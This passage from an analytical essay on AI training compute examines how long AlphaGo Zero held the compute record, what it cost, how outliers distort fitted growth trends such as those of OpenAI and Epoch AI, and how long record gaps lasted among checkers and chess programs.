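| AlphaGo Zero's training compute | about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP | a little over 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-3 compared with AlphaGo Zero | 1.5 times as much | slightly less |
| First system with any lead | GPT-3, May 2020 | probably Jurassic-1 Jumbo, August 2021 |
| Gap, any increase | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 10 months |
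| First system with a twofold lead | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 |
| Gap, twofold margin | 4 years | 4 years |

The first figure for Lyzhov comes from dividing GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ by his ratio of 1.5. It's slightly above the value he seems to have read off OpenAI's chart, but the difference doesn't affect either gap.

Whether the shorter or the longer gap is correct depends on how many moves the average self-play game lasted. In the calculation above, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used equal compute if the average was just over 200. At 200 moves GPT-3 is ahead by about 1%, and at 211 AlphaGo Zero is ahead by a few percent. Nobody outside DeepMind knows the average to within ten moves, but a difference that small can change the gap by more than a year. Even at 211 moves, GPT-3 would be ahead if a transposition table had saved AlphaGo Zero a tenth of its evaluations.

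Even GPT-3's 1.5-fold lead in Lyzhov's comparison is uncertain. To allow for errors, Sevilla and colleagues multiply each estimate by a random factor between a half and two, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. If we do this to both systems, AlphaGo Zero is ahead of GPT-3 about one time in four. If we do the same with Megatron-Turing NLG, using the lower value for it and the higher one for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Zero is ahead only about 4% of the time.

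The twofold margin recommended in the previous section is meant for cases like this one. With that margin, both columns of the table show the same successor and a gap of four years. The result changes if we treat OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase as an exact figure. That puts AlphaGo Zero at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-3 narrowly clears the margin and ends the gap after two years and seven months. I think four years is the better figure for how long it took until a system had clearly used more computation, but AlphaGo Zero may have lost first place at any point from May 2020 onwards.

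## Why nobody trained a larger system for years

In 2018 or 2019, a large technology company with its own hardware could probably have beaten AlphaGo Zero's record for a few million dollars. Keeping up with the trend OpenAI had described would have cost far more. By 2021, it would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3, which Lyzhov expected to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion (*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*). That cost may explain why the trend broke, but not why nobody passed AlphaGo Zero for at least two years and seven months.

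### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost range from $1.5 million to $35 million, largely because they cover different things. It is a coincidence that two of them are $35 million.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates what an outsider would have paid to repeat the work at Google's public price in March 2018, $6.50 an hour for each TPU. The three-day run, with an estimated 6,380 TPUs, would have cost about $3 million. The 40-day run would have cost $35 million, because it played almost six times as many games and its larger network needed about twice as long for each move.

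The other $35 million figure is for hardware. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero had cost as much as that, according to a news report that Carey quotes. Carey allowed for DeepMind's use of the hardware on other projects, added costs such as electricity, and arrived at an estimate of $10 million to $30 million.

Carey then made a second estimate from the rental price, guessing that computing costs Google about a tenth of what it charges the public. This gives about $3 million for the final run, or $3 million to $10 million including earlier experiments. His overall figure of about $10 million is where the two ranges meet. It depends heavily on guesses about Google's margin and what share of the hardware's price to assign to AlphaGo Zero.

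The lowest figure, $1.5 million, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The paper divides a system's training compute by the computation that a dollar's worth of typical GPUs would have delivered at the time. It assumes that these graphics chips, which most laboratories use to train their models, last two years and run at 35% of their peak speed. AlphaGo Zero ran on TPUs, so the figure estimates the cost of a comparable run on GPUs.

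| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million | Renting TPUs for the 40-day run at public prices | *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* |
| Up to $35 million | Buying hardware that other projects also used | Hassabis, quoted by Carey |
| About $10 million | Computation for the whole project, including experiments | Carey |
| About $3 million | The final run at Google's internal cost | Carey |
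| $1.5 million | Hardware for the final run, at typical GPU prices | Epoch AI |

Even $10 million was only about 0.06% of the $16.6 billion Google spent on research and development in 2017. Computation also got cheaper, as the computing speed a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. By Epoch AI's method, GPT-3's final run cost only $0.7 million, about half as much as AlphaGo Zero's. Several companies could therefore have afforded a larger run well before 2020, but they either didn't want one or couldn't carry it out.

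### Why DeepMind could spend so much on Go

Most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into playing games, which is easy to divide among many machines. In the three-day run, DeepMind updated the network on 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs, and probably used thousands of TPUs to play the games. It divided the work similarly for AlphaZero. According to Current Analysis' *The Chess Dominance of Google’s AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017), DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

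DeepMind could put a huge amount of computation into Go without a large cluster of tightly connected chips, because machines that play separate games hardly need to communicate. A language model trained with a similar amount of computation would have needed such a cluster. Chips that train one network together have to exchange results constantly, and Epoch AI describes the speed of that exchange as a bottleneck.

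DeepMind also had an unusually generous owner. The magazine feature *DeepMind and Google* lists access to cash flow and computing power among the benefits of belonging to Google. Even so, Hassabis told a Google conference in Toronto that DeepMind had shut down the experiment before finding out how strong AlphaGo Zero could become. "We needed the computers for something else," he said, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the American Go Association. DeepMind's later game-playing systems, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, used less computation than AlphaGo Zero.

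If AlphaGo Zero's unusual budget were the whole explanation, there should be no long gap in data that leave it out. But Epoch AI also estimated costs for 48 systems trained on Nvidia GPUs, none of them an AlphaGo program. In that group, GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, held the record at about $300,000 until GPT-3 reached $1.1 million more than three and a half years later. (GPT-3's figure is higher here because it uses the price of the actual chips.)

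This comparison is weakened by leaving out large systems trained on TPUs, such as T5 and AlphaStar. The earlier list of compute records includes them but not AlphaGo Zero, and GNMT's record still stood there for three years with a twofold margin. GNMT was itself far above the trend, so its record may also have lasted partly because one project was unusually expensive. But Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest systems slowed around 2018 even with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, so something seems to have held back other developers too.

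### Language models had far to climb

All the systems that had passed AlphaGo Zero by early 2022 were language models, and most language models had started far below it. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest systems of any kind. That date fits the release of GPT-3 well, but the 90% range for when the slowdown began runs from April 2019 to December 2021.

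Growth at this speed would take about as long as the gap lasted. By OpenAI's estimates, the original Transformer of June 2017 used about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. At 9.5-fold growth a year, making up that difference takes 4.4 years, until late 2021, close to the date of Megatron-Turing NLG, the first system with a clear lead over AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 reached about AlphaGo Zero's level in only three years, which required roughly 27-fold growth a year, so OpenAI increased compute much faster than the typical developer.

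The calculation is rough because the Transformer is only one possible starting point. GNMT, also a language system, had used several hundred times as much computation nine months earlier. Epoch AI has only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before June 2017, so it is hard to say where the growth in computation began.

Language models needed years to pass AlphaGo Zero because they started from a low point. This doesn't explain why nobody trained a larger system for images or games in the meantime, or why language models grew as fast as they did.

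### Clusters, chips and budgets

Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could quickly increase training compute by using more existing chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this "one plausible story" and says it isn't confident in it.

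The record list fits that threshold well. GNMT reached two-thirds of 10²² FLOP in September 2016, but no system on the list passed 10²² FLOP until Megatron-BERT three years later.

Chip speeds show how large a cluster these runs needed. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists the peak speeds and release dates of Nvidia's main training chips. The P100, released in June 2016, could do 1.9 × 10¹³ operations a second. The V100, whose 32-gigabyte version the paper dates to March 2018, could do 1.25 × 10¹⁴. The table assumes the chips run at 35% of peak speed, as in Epoch AI's cost estimates.

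| Size of a 30-day run | P100 chips needed | V100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | about 580 | about 90 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | about 18,000 | about 2,700 |

A run the size of GPT-3 was hardly practical on P100s, so hardware was probably an obstacle for most laboratories in 2017. It's a weaker explanation for 2019, when fewer than a hundred V100s could perform 10²² FLOP in a month. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which had been on sale for about two years. Nvidia released their successor, the A100, in the same month that GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 therefore didn't depend on a new chip, although OpenAI may have needed those two years to get access to a large enough cluster.

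By January 2020 at the latest, Google had enough hardware to match AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Training its chatbot Meena took about 9 × 10²² FLOP over 30 days, according to the corrected version of Lyzhov's estimate. A run of about three and a half months on the same machines would have matched even the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

Supply disruptions may have played a part, but the evidence is very thin. A commenter under Lyzhov's post wrote that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had recently named disruptions in supply and demand as one cause of the slowdown. The comment is second-hand and gives no dates or figures. There is better evidence of a later shortage. *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that was out by May 2022, reported that excess demand was driving GPU prices to two or three times retail. A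 shortage at that time might have delayed the systems that followed GPT-3, but it can't explain why nobody passed AlphaGo Zero in 2018 or 2019. Even at three times the price, GPT-3's hardware would have cost only about $3 million by Epoch AI's estimate.

CSET also gave the expense of training as a reason to expect slower growth. The evidence on this point is stronger, at least for the end of OpenAI's trend. By Carey's figures, the cost of the largest run had to rise five- to eightfold a year to stay on that trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Carey had calculated that companies could keep pace for 3.5 to 4.5 years, until a single run cost $20 billion. They fell behind when runs still cost a few million dollars, so they must have stopped for some reason other than being unable to pay.

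### What changed with GPT-3

Developers may have had no good reason to train anything larger. A Go program had little commercial value, and DeepMind gave away the method behind it. When DeepMind was about to publish AlphaZero's details in a journal, The Times called this "rather odd for a supposedly money-making enterprise". Another commenter under Lyzhov's post made the general point that research money is finite, so a very large model has to either earn revenue or test something that needs the size.

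The lack of a product can't fully explain the gap, because AlphaGo Zero had no product either. OpenAI had to pay for GPT-3's training before the model could earn anything, and in 2021 the same commenter was still asking what money it had made. If commercial reasons mattered in 2020, it must have been because OpenAI expected future revenue.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in their paper on scaling laws that language models improve predictably with more parameters, training text and computation. Developers could now use small models to estimate how much better a much larger one would be. AlphaGo Zero's success had given them no such forecast for language, and a stronger Go program would have been of limited use because AlphaGo Zero could already beat every human player.

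GPT-3 followed four months later. Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, worked on both papers, so OpenAI probably knew the main results well before January. OpenAI also trained several smaller versions of GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues estimate that these took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, more than any single language model on the record list before GPT-3.

The timing suggests that evidence about scaling helped to end the gap, but OpenAI also had a partnership with Microsoft, a major cloud provider, and easier access to hardware could have led to a larger run at about the same time. The growth in budgets afterwards is stronger evidence. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware for all of GPT-3's development cost about $4 million, and that hardware for GPT-4, released less than three years later, cost about $90 million. Companies evidently could raise much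 larger sums once they expected a large model to be worth it.

### Hardware or willingness to spend

Most of these explanations can be true together. DeepMind set a very high record on a task that was easy to divide among machines, while language models were still small and few developers had reason to spend millions on a single training run. It is harder to tell whether other developers lacked the hardware for a larger run or didn't think it was worth the money.

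The reason may differ between companies. Google had enough TPUs, and Hassabis's remark and the Meena run suggest that it chose to use them for other things. A laboratory that depended on GPUs may have been unable to train anything as large as GPT-3 before 2018 or 2019, however much it was willing to spend.

Laboratories' internal records could settle much of this. If a laboratory's largest run in 2019 took up most of its chips for months, hardware was probably the limit. If it instead divided its chips among hundreds of small experiments, it could have trained a larger system but chose not to. GPU prices and waiting times from 2018 and 2019 would also test the supply explanation, since a shortage should have raised both. Without such records, Epoch AI says of the wider slowdown that "we don't have enough information to discern what caused this slowdown".

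## How the AlphaGo Zero gap changed estimates of the trend

Estimates of how sharply growth in training compute slowed after 2017 depend on how analysts fit a line to the data, and AlphaGo Zero can make that line steeper or flatter. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of training compute against publication date, because growth at a constant rate forms a straight line on that scale. They then fit a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the distances are squared, an outlier has a lot of influence on the line, and it changes the slope most when it is near the start or end of the series.

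### What one high value does to a fitted line

Suppose training compute in a hypothetical field quadruples every year, except that in year 4 one laboratory uses 16 times the trend value.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest system of the year | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |

An analyst in year 4 fits a line to the five points so far, ending with the big system, and finds growth of sevenfold a year. In year 8, a second analyst measures growth since the big system by fitting the five points from year 4 onwards, and finds only 2.3-fold a year. Together the two fits suggest a severe slowdown, although the rest of the field quadrupled every year. A line through all nine points rises exactly fourfold a year, because a high value in the middle of a series raises the whole line without changing its slope.

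Fitting only the record systems makes the apparent slowdown larger. The systems of years 5 and 6 don't beat the record, so the second analyst can fit only years 4, 7 and 8, and the fitted line rises just 1.9-fold a year.

### OpenAI's line and the debate in 2018

AlphaGo Zero probably had only a small effect on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. OpenAI fitted its line to 15 systems, with AlphaGo Zero close to the end, where a high value makes the line steeper. OpenAI published worked calculations for eleven of the other systems, and a line through those eleven doubles about every 3.6 months. Adding AlphaGo Zero at 1,700 petaflop/s-days shortens this only to about 3.3 months, because GNMT and other large systems from late 2016 had already made the line steep.

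Sevilla and colleagues checked the same period with 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Leaving out the seven largest-scale systems, including AlphaGo Zero, lengthened it to 4.5 months. The 95% ranges for the two figures overlap widely, but both figures are well below the six months or so they found for 2010 to 2022. Compute seems to have grown unusually fast in those years, even without the AlphaGo programs.

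OpenAI thought the growth could continue for several more years. By its estimates, the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computation to run finished models, and could move some of the chips doing this to training. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the growth.

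Carey estimated that companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government for five or six if it spent 1% of GDP on a single run, about the peak share of the Manhattan Project. A thousandfold fall in the price of computation, beyond the normal improvement, would add only three or four years. Carey therefore put the upper limit at about ten years, though he thought the trend could end sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than expected. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that he expected growth at this rate to continue for five more years on proven hardware, longer than any private company could have afforded by Carey's estimates.

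Carey also considered which milestones the trend would reach if it did continue. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, with a median estimate of about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The trend would have passed this by early 2022. The largest known system at that time, Megatron-Turing NLG, had used about 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 came close to the milestone in July 2025, with an estimated 5.8 million.

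Garfinkel questioned what the growth meant, however long it lasted. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would run into limits sooner. He noted that people worry when spending on drug development rises but output stays steady, and he saw no obvious reason to read AI differently. He added that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so they are of little use to someone who thinks progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher.

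### Two readings of GPT-3

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (April 2021), Lyzhov claimed that growth had stalled. By Lyzhov's count, the largest training run doubled in size less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times in the three years before.

The comparison is correct on Lyzhov's estimates, but its dividing date comes just after AlphaGo Zero, so the earlier period includes the whole jump and the later one starts at AlphaGo Zero's level. Without the AlphaGo programs, there were about 5.5 doublings in the 44 months from GNMT in September 2016 to GPT-3 in May 2020, or one every eight months. That is still less than half as fast as OpenAI's line, so the slowdown was real but much milder than Lyzhov's count suggests.

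In January 2022, CSET concluded from the same history that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. It compared GPT-3 with the fitted line, while Lyzhov compared it with the highest earlier point. On CSET's line, the largest model of May 2020 should have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,600, which put it about eight months behind the line.

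CSET's line, extended back to October 2017, gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly 50 times that much compute. Other developers could therefore have stayed fairly close to the line for two and a half years without passing AlphaGo Zero. The gap also explains why Lyzhov thought a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3 would be enough to return to the trend in 2021. A 3.4-month doubling that started from AlphaGo Zero's own level would have required a run about 3,500 times the size of GPT-3.

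CSET's reading of the trend soon became hard to defend. On its trend line, a training run at the end of 2021 would have used more than a million petaflop/s-days, about 100 times what Megatron-Turing NLG had used. CSET had expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, because otherwise a single run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year by mid-2026.

### Fits with more data

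Later analysts had many more systems to work with, and their results differ mainly because they counted different ones. The table below gives each result as growth per year and as a doubling time.

| Source | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.6-fold | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs | 2018–2020 | under 1.4-fold | over 2 years |
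| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2012–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale group | Sept 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Records, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016–2022 | 2.7-fold | 8.5 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Records, without them | 2016–2022 | 3.0-fold | 7.5 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable systems | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
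| Epoch AI | Top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top 10, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top 10, without them | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had mixed two kinds of system, and they separated out a "large-scale" group that starts with the first AlphaGo in late 2015. A system belongs to this group if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. They chose this threshold to reproduce a selection they had first made by eye. Lower thresholds add more systems, but the group's doubling time for 2016 to 2022 stays between 10 and 12 months.

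Compute in this group seems to grow more slowly than in the rest of the field, partly because of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted the group in two parts, divided at AlphaZero in December 2017. The doubling time was 3.0 months in the first part and 8.7 months in the second, but 10.7 months for the group as a whole. Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the trend drops between them. The first fitted line ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the second starts at 10²², one-thirtieth as high. The invented series has a similar drop from year 4 to year 5.

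In the paper's fits to record systems, by contrast, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero mostly add uncertainty, because they are unusual and there are so few records. Removing them changes the doubling time only from 8.5 to 7.5 months, but the fitted line then accounts for 93% of the variation in the data instead of 66%. (The paper's text gives the 8.5-month figure as one year, which does not match its table.)

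Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, kept only systems that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. He then compared how well a straight line and a line with one bend described them, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The line with a bend scored better by 32, and it showed slower growth after the bend. By the scale Lohn cites, a difference of 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

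AlphaGo Zero can affect this test both through its own data point and by changing which other systems are included. While GNMT held the record, a system needed about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to qualify. If AlphaGo Zero used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it raised the threshold to 3 × 10²², which excludes Megatron-BERT, from September 2019. Only the systems nearest to AlphaGo Zero's level remain in the following years, and this flattens the later part of the trend line. The slowdown may still be real, but a score of 32 overstates the independent evidence for it.

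### Why Epoch AI moved to a running top 10

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates, more than three times as many as in 2022. It also adopted its top-10 definition of a frontier model, which gave growth of 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The old threshold, based on standard deviations, would have given 3.7-fold. Epoch AI preferred the new definition because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to systems with very little compute.

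A single huge system can keep later systems off a list of records for years, but it takes up only one place in a running top 10. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero take two, so a new system can still enter even if it is much smaller than either. The length of the list makes little difference to the estimated trend. Epoch AI found growth of between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for every length from 5 to 20.

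The two AlphaGo systems barely change the estimate of growth over the whole period, which is 5.26-fold a year with them and 5.30-fold without, as expected for high values near the middle of a series. They matter much more when the trend line has a bend in 2018. Growth after the bend is then 3.3-fold a year with them (90% range 2.8 to 4.1) and 4.2-fold without them (3.6 to 4.9). The ranges overlap, but projections from the two central rates differ by a factor of more than three after five years.

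Without the AlphaGo systems, a bend still has a better BIC than a straight line, by about 21 points instead of 38. The growth rate after the bend is less certain, because it also depends on whether the model allows a sudden jump in level as well as a change in slope. If the model allows a jump, estimated growth after the bend is 4.4-fold a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8-fold without them. A downward jump can account for most of AlphaGo Zero's height, which then has less effect on the slope. Epoch AI recommended describing recent growth at the frontier as about fourfold a year, but said it wasn't confident in its interpretation.

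### Whether to leave AlphaGo Zero out

Epoch AI excluded the two systems from its preferred fit as "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because so much of their compute went into simulated games. There is good reason to leave them out when predicting the size of future language models, since DeepMind's spending on Go is weak evidence of what other developers could or would spend on text. Excluding them also makes the data less noisy.

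But excluding a point because it is far from the line makes almost any trend look more regular than it was. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was real, and Epoch AI excluded it years after its distorting effect on the chart was well known. Epoch kept GNMT, which was also far above the trend in 2016. Sevilla and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their main fits, removing outliers with very little compute and keeping the very large ones because they wanted to study frontier systems.

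The claim that AlphaGo Zero is atypical has also weakened. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. Producing these attempts takes computation, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. If such training comes to dominate the largest runs, AlphaGo Zero will look more like an early example of it than an exception.

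The fit without AlphaGo Zero is better for estimating how fast the leading developers' training runs are growing. But a forecast of the largest single run has to allow for one developer's run being far larger than the others', and AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that this can happen. Reporting both results, as Epoch AI did, is safest because it shows readers how much the estimates depend on two systems.

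### What happened to growth after 2021

Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling had ended, but training compute kept growing. The trend would have required a system with 100 times GPT-3's compute by April 2021. The first known system to exceed that level was Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, at about 160 times. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year.

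In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table shows those projections, extended to Grok 4 by the same arithmetic, alongside two alternatives for comparison.

| Projection (FLOP) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year from GPT-3 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Fivefold a year from GPT-3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
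| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling from GPT-3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Fourfold a year from AlphaGo Zero | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Extrapolating from GPT-3 at fourfold growth a year comes within a factor of about two of the training compute of all three systems. This is a weak test for the first two, because Epoch AI already knew their compute and had included them in the data behind its growth rates. Epoch AI therefore also tested what someone could have predicted using only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year across all notable models and 6.9-fold a year among the top 10. Growth of threefold to sevenfold a year would have put the largest model of March 2023 between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range is too wide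 to be much use.

Grok 4 is a better test because xAI released it more than a year after Epoch AI's data ended. Its estimated compute falls between the fourfold and fivefold projections, but that estimate is speculative.

The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. Projecting the same fourfold growth from AlphaGo Zero overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of almost 30. GPT-3 works as a starting point because by 2020 the leading language models had caught up with the largest systems of any kind. A forecaster in 2018 would have had to recognise that AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend and start from a lower level, such as the fitted line.

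The latest published rate is slightly higher than the one from 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, with the trend among the five largest up about 10,000-fold. A September 2026 summary from Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the growth rate. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold a year, close to its 2024 estimate.

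None of these figures measures growth in 2025 and 2026 separately. A single rate fitted to six years of data can stay near fivefold for some time after growth has slowed, because the older points keep the fitted rate high. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, so there is little recent data on the largest runs.

Trends in chip sales and training time give some reason to expect training compute to grow more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The length of training runs has also grown, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in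 training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same pace.

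## Gaps between the strongest game-playing programs

Analysts can estimate a system's training compute from a paper, even if nobody can run the system any more. But comparing the playing strength of programs requires games between them or against a common opponent. Some of the longest records in games belong to programs that stopped playing while they were still ahead, so it is hard to say when another program passed them.

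Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. Conversely, a program that scores a share p of the points in a match has a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 60% means a lead of about 70 points. If the program wins every game, the formula gives no finite answer, and the match shows only that the lead is large.

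### Checkers

Arthur Samuel began developing a checkers program in the 1950s, and in 1963 it won one game in a match against a capable player. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) write in *Checkers Is Solved* that people exaggerated this result over time, until some claimed that checkers was "solved". The next program in their account is Chinook, which began in 1989 and earned the right to play for the world championship a year later.

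If no better program appeared in between, Samuel's record stood for 27 years. This is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower, because the account covers no other programs between 1963 and 1989.

Chinook's developers had trouble proving that it was the best checkers player ever. The human champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but no match could show whether it was stronger than Tinsley. Schaeffer and colleagues got around this by solving the game, since a program that provably never loses can at least draw with any player, including Tinsley.

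The team worked on checkers from both ends of the game. They computed whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw, starting with one piece on the board, then two, and so on, until they had covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A second search ran forward from the opening until its lines of play reached these positions. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute. The team stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, faster computers could repeat the seven years of work in a month. The finished proof, published in July 2007, shows that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

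No later program can beat one that follows this proof from the normal starting position, but a later program could still get a higher rating. The proof doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake, so another program could win more often against players who make mistakes. Tournament games also begin with three randomly chosen moves, and Schaeffer and colleagues needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible openings to prove their result.

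### Chess rating lists

Chess has much better data, because volunteers have played programs against one another for decades and published the ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tested programs on standard hardware at tournament speed until it ended its list in 2023. The list's top rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 3,573 at the end of 2020, an average of 54 points a year. Of the 38 year-ends after 1984 with a listed leader, 32 had a new highest rating.

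AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures sudden jumps in these ratings in years of normal progress. It finds none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The only jump it describes as notable was worth four years and came in 2008, when a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The longest flat stretch on the SSDF list came right after that jump. The table compares the SSDF list with two other volunteer lists, CCRL and CEGT, using figures from *ELO progression measured by year* for programs running on a single processor.

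| Year-end | SSDF top rating | CCRL top rating | CEGT top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,935 | 2,964 | 2,813 |
| 2008 | 3,238 | 3,051 | 2,920 |
| 2009 | 3,232 | 3,051 | 2,920 |
| 2010 | 3,227 | 3,080 | 2,961 |
| 2011 | 3,216 | 3,127 | 3,019 |
| 2012 | 3,221 | 3,162 | 3,071 |
| 2013 | 3,241 | 3,169 | 3,089 |

On the SSDF list, the 2008 rating stood for five years, until the program Komodo beat it by three points. On the other two lists, a new program had a higher rating by 2010.

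Part of the difference comes from hardware. SSDF introduced faster computers at about the same time as Deep Rybka 3, and the average program on its list gained about 120 points. The new computers may therefore account for about 40% of the 303-point jump. The lists also seem to have covered different programs. Houdini led both CCRL and CEGT from 2011 to 2013 but was never SSDF's year-end leader, presumably because SSDF wasn't testing it.

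The five-year gap is also misleading because Elo ratings drift. Deep Rybka 3's rating fell by 11 points in two years on the same hardware. Its successor, Deep Rybka 4, led the list at the end of 2011 with 3,216, even though that was below Deep Rybka 3's peak rating. If we go by which program led the list, the gap was about three years. Comparing programs within one edition of a list is safer than comparing ratings from different years.

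By 2013, SSDF's top rating was within 20 points of the level it would have reached by growing steadily at 54 points a year from 2007. The flat years followed an unusually large jump and returned the list to its usual trend, so they are poor evidence that chess programming had stalled.

Even the size of the long-run gain depends on the list. From 2006 to 2021, the best single-processor rating rose by 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT. *ELO progression measured by year* notes that the two lists calculate ratings with different software, and relays grandmaster Larry Kaufman's suggestion that CCRL's software gives draws too much weight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in their AlphaZero paper that draws also narrow the differences between chess ratings. This may be why SSDF's top rating rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023. By the definitions used here, that period is a plateau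 but not a long gap, because the top rating still set a small record every year.

### When another program passed Deep Blue

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It never played another match, and IBM dismantled it a year later, according to *Humans Are No Match For Computers In Chess World* (Lyman, 2008).

People can still test old chess programs that run on ordinary hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports such a test with Stockfish, a leading open-source program. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as version 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Deep Blue depended on specially built chips, so people have to estimate its strength from indirect evidence.

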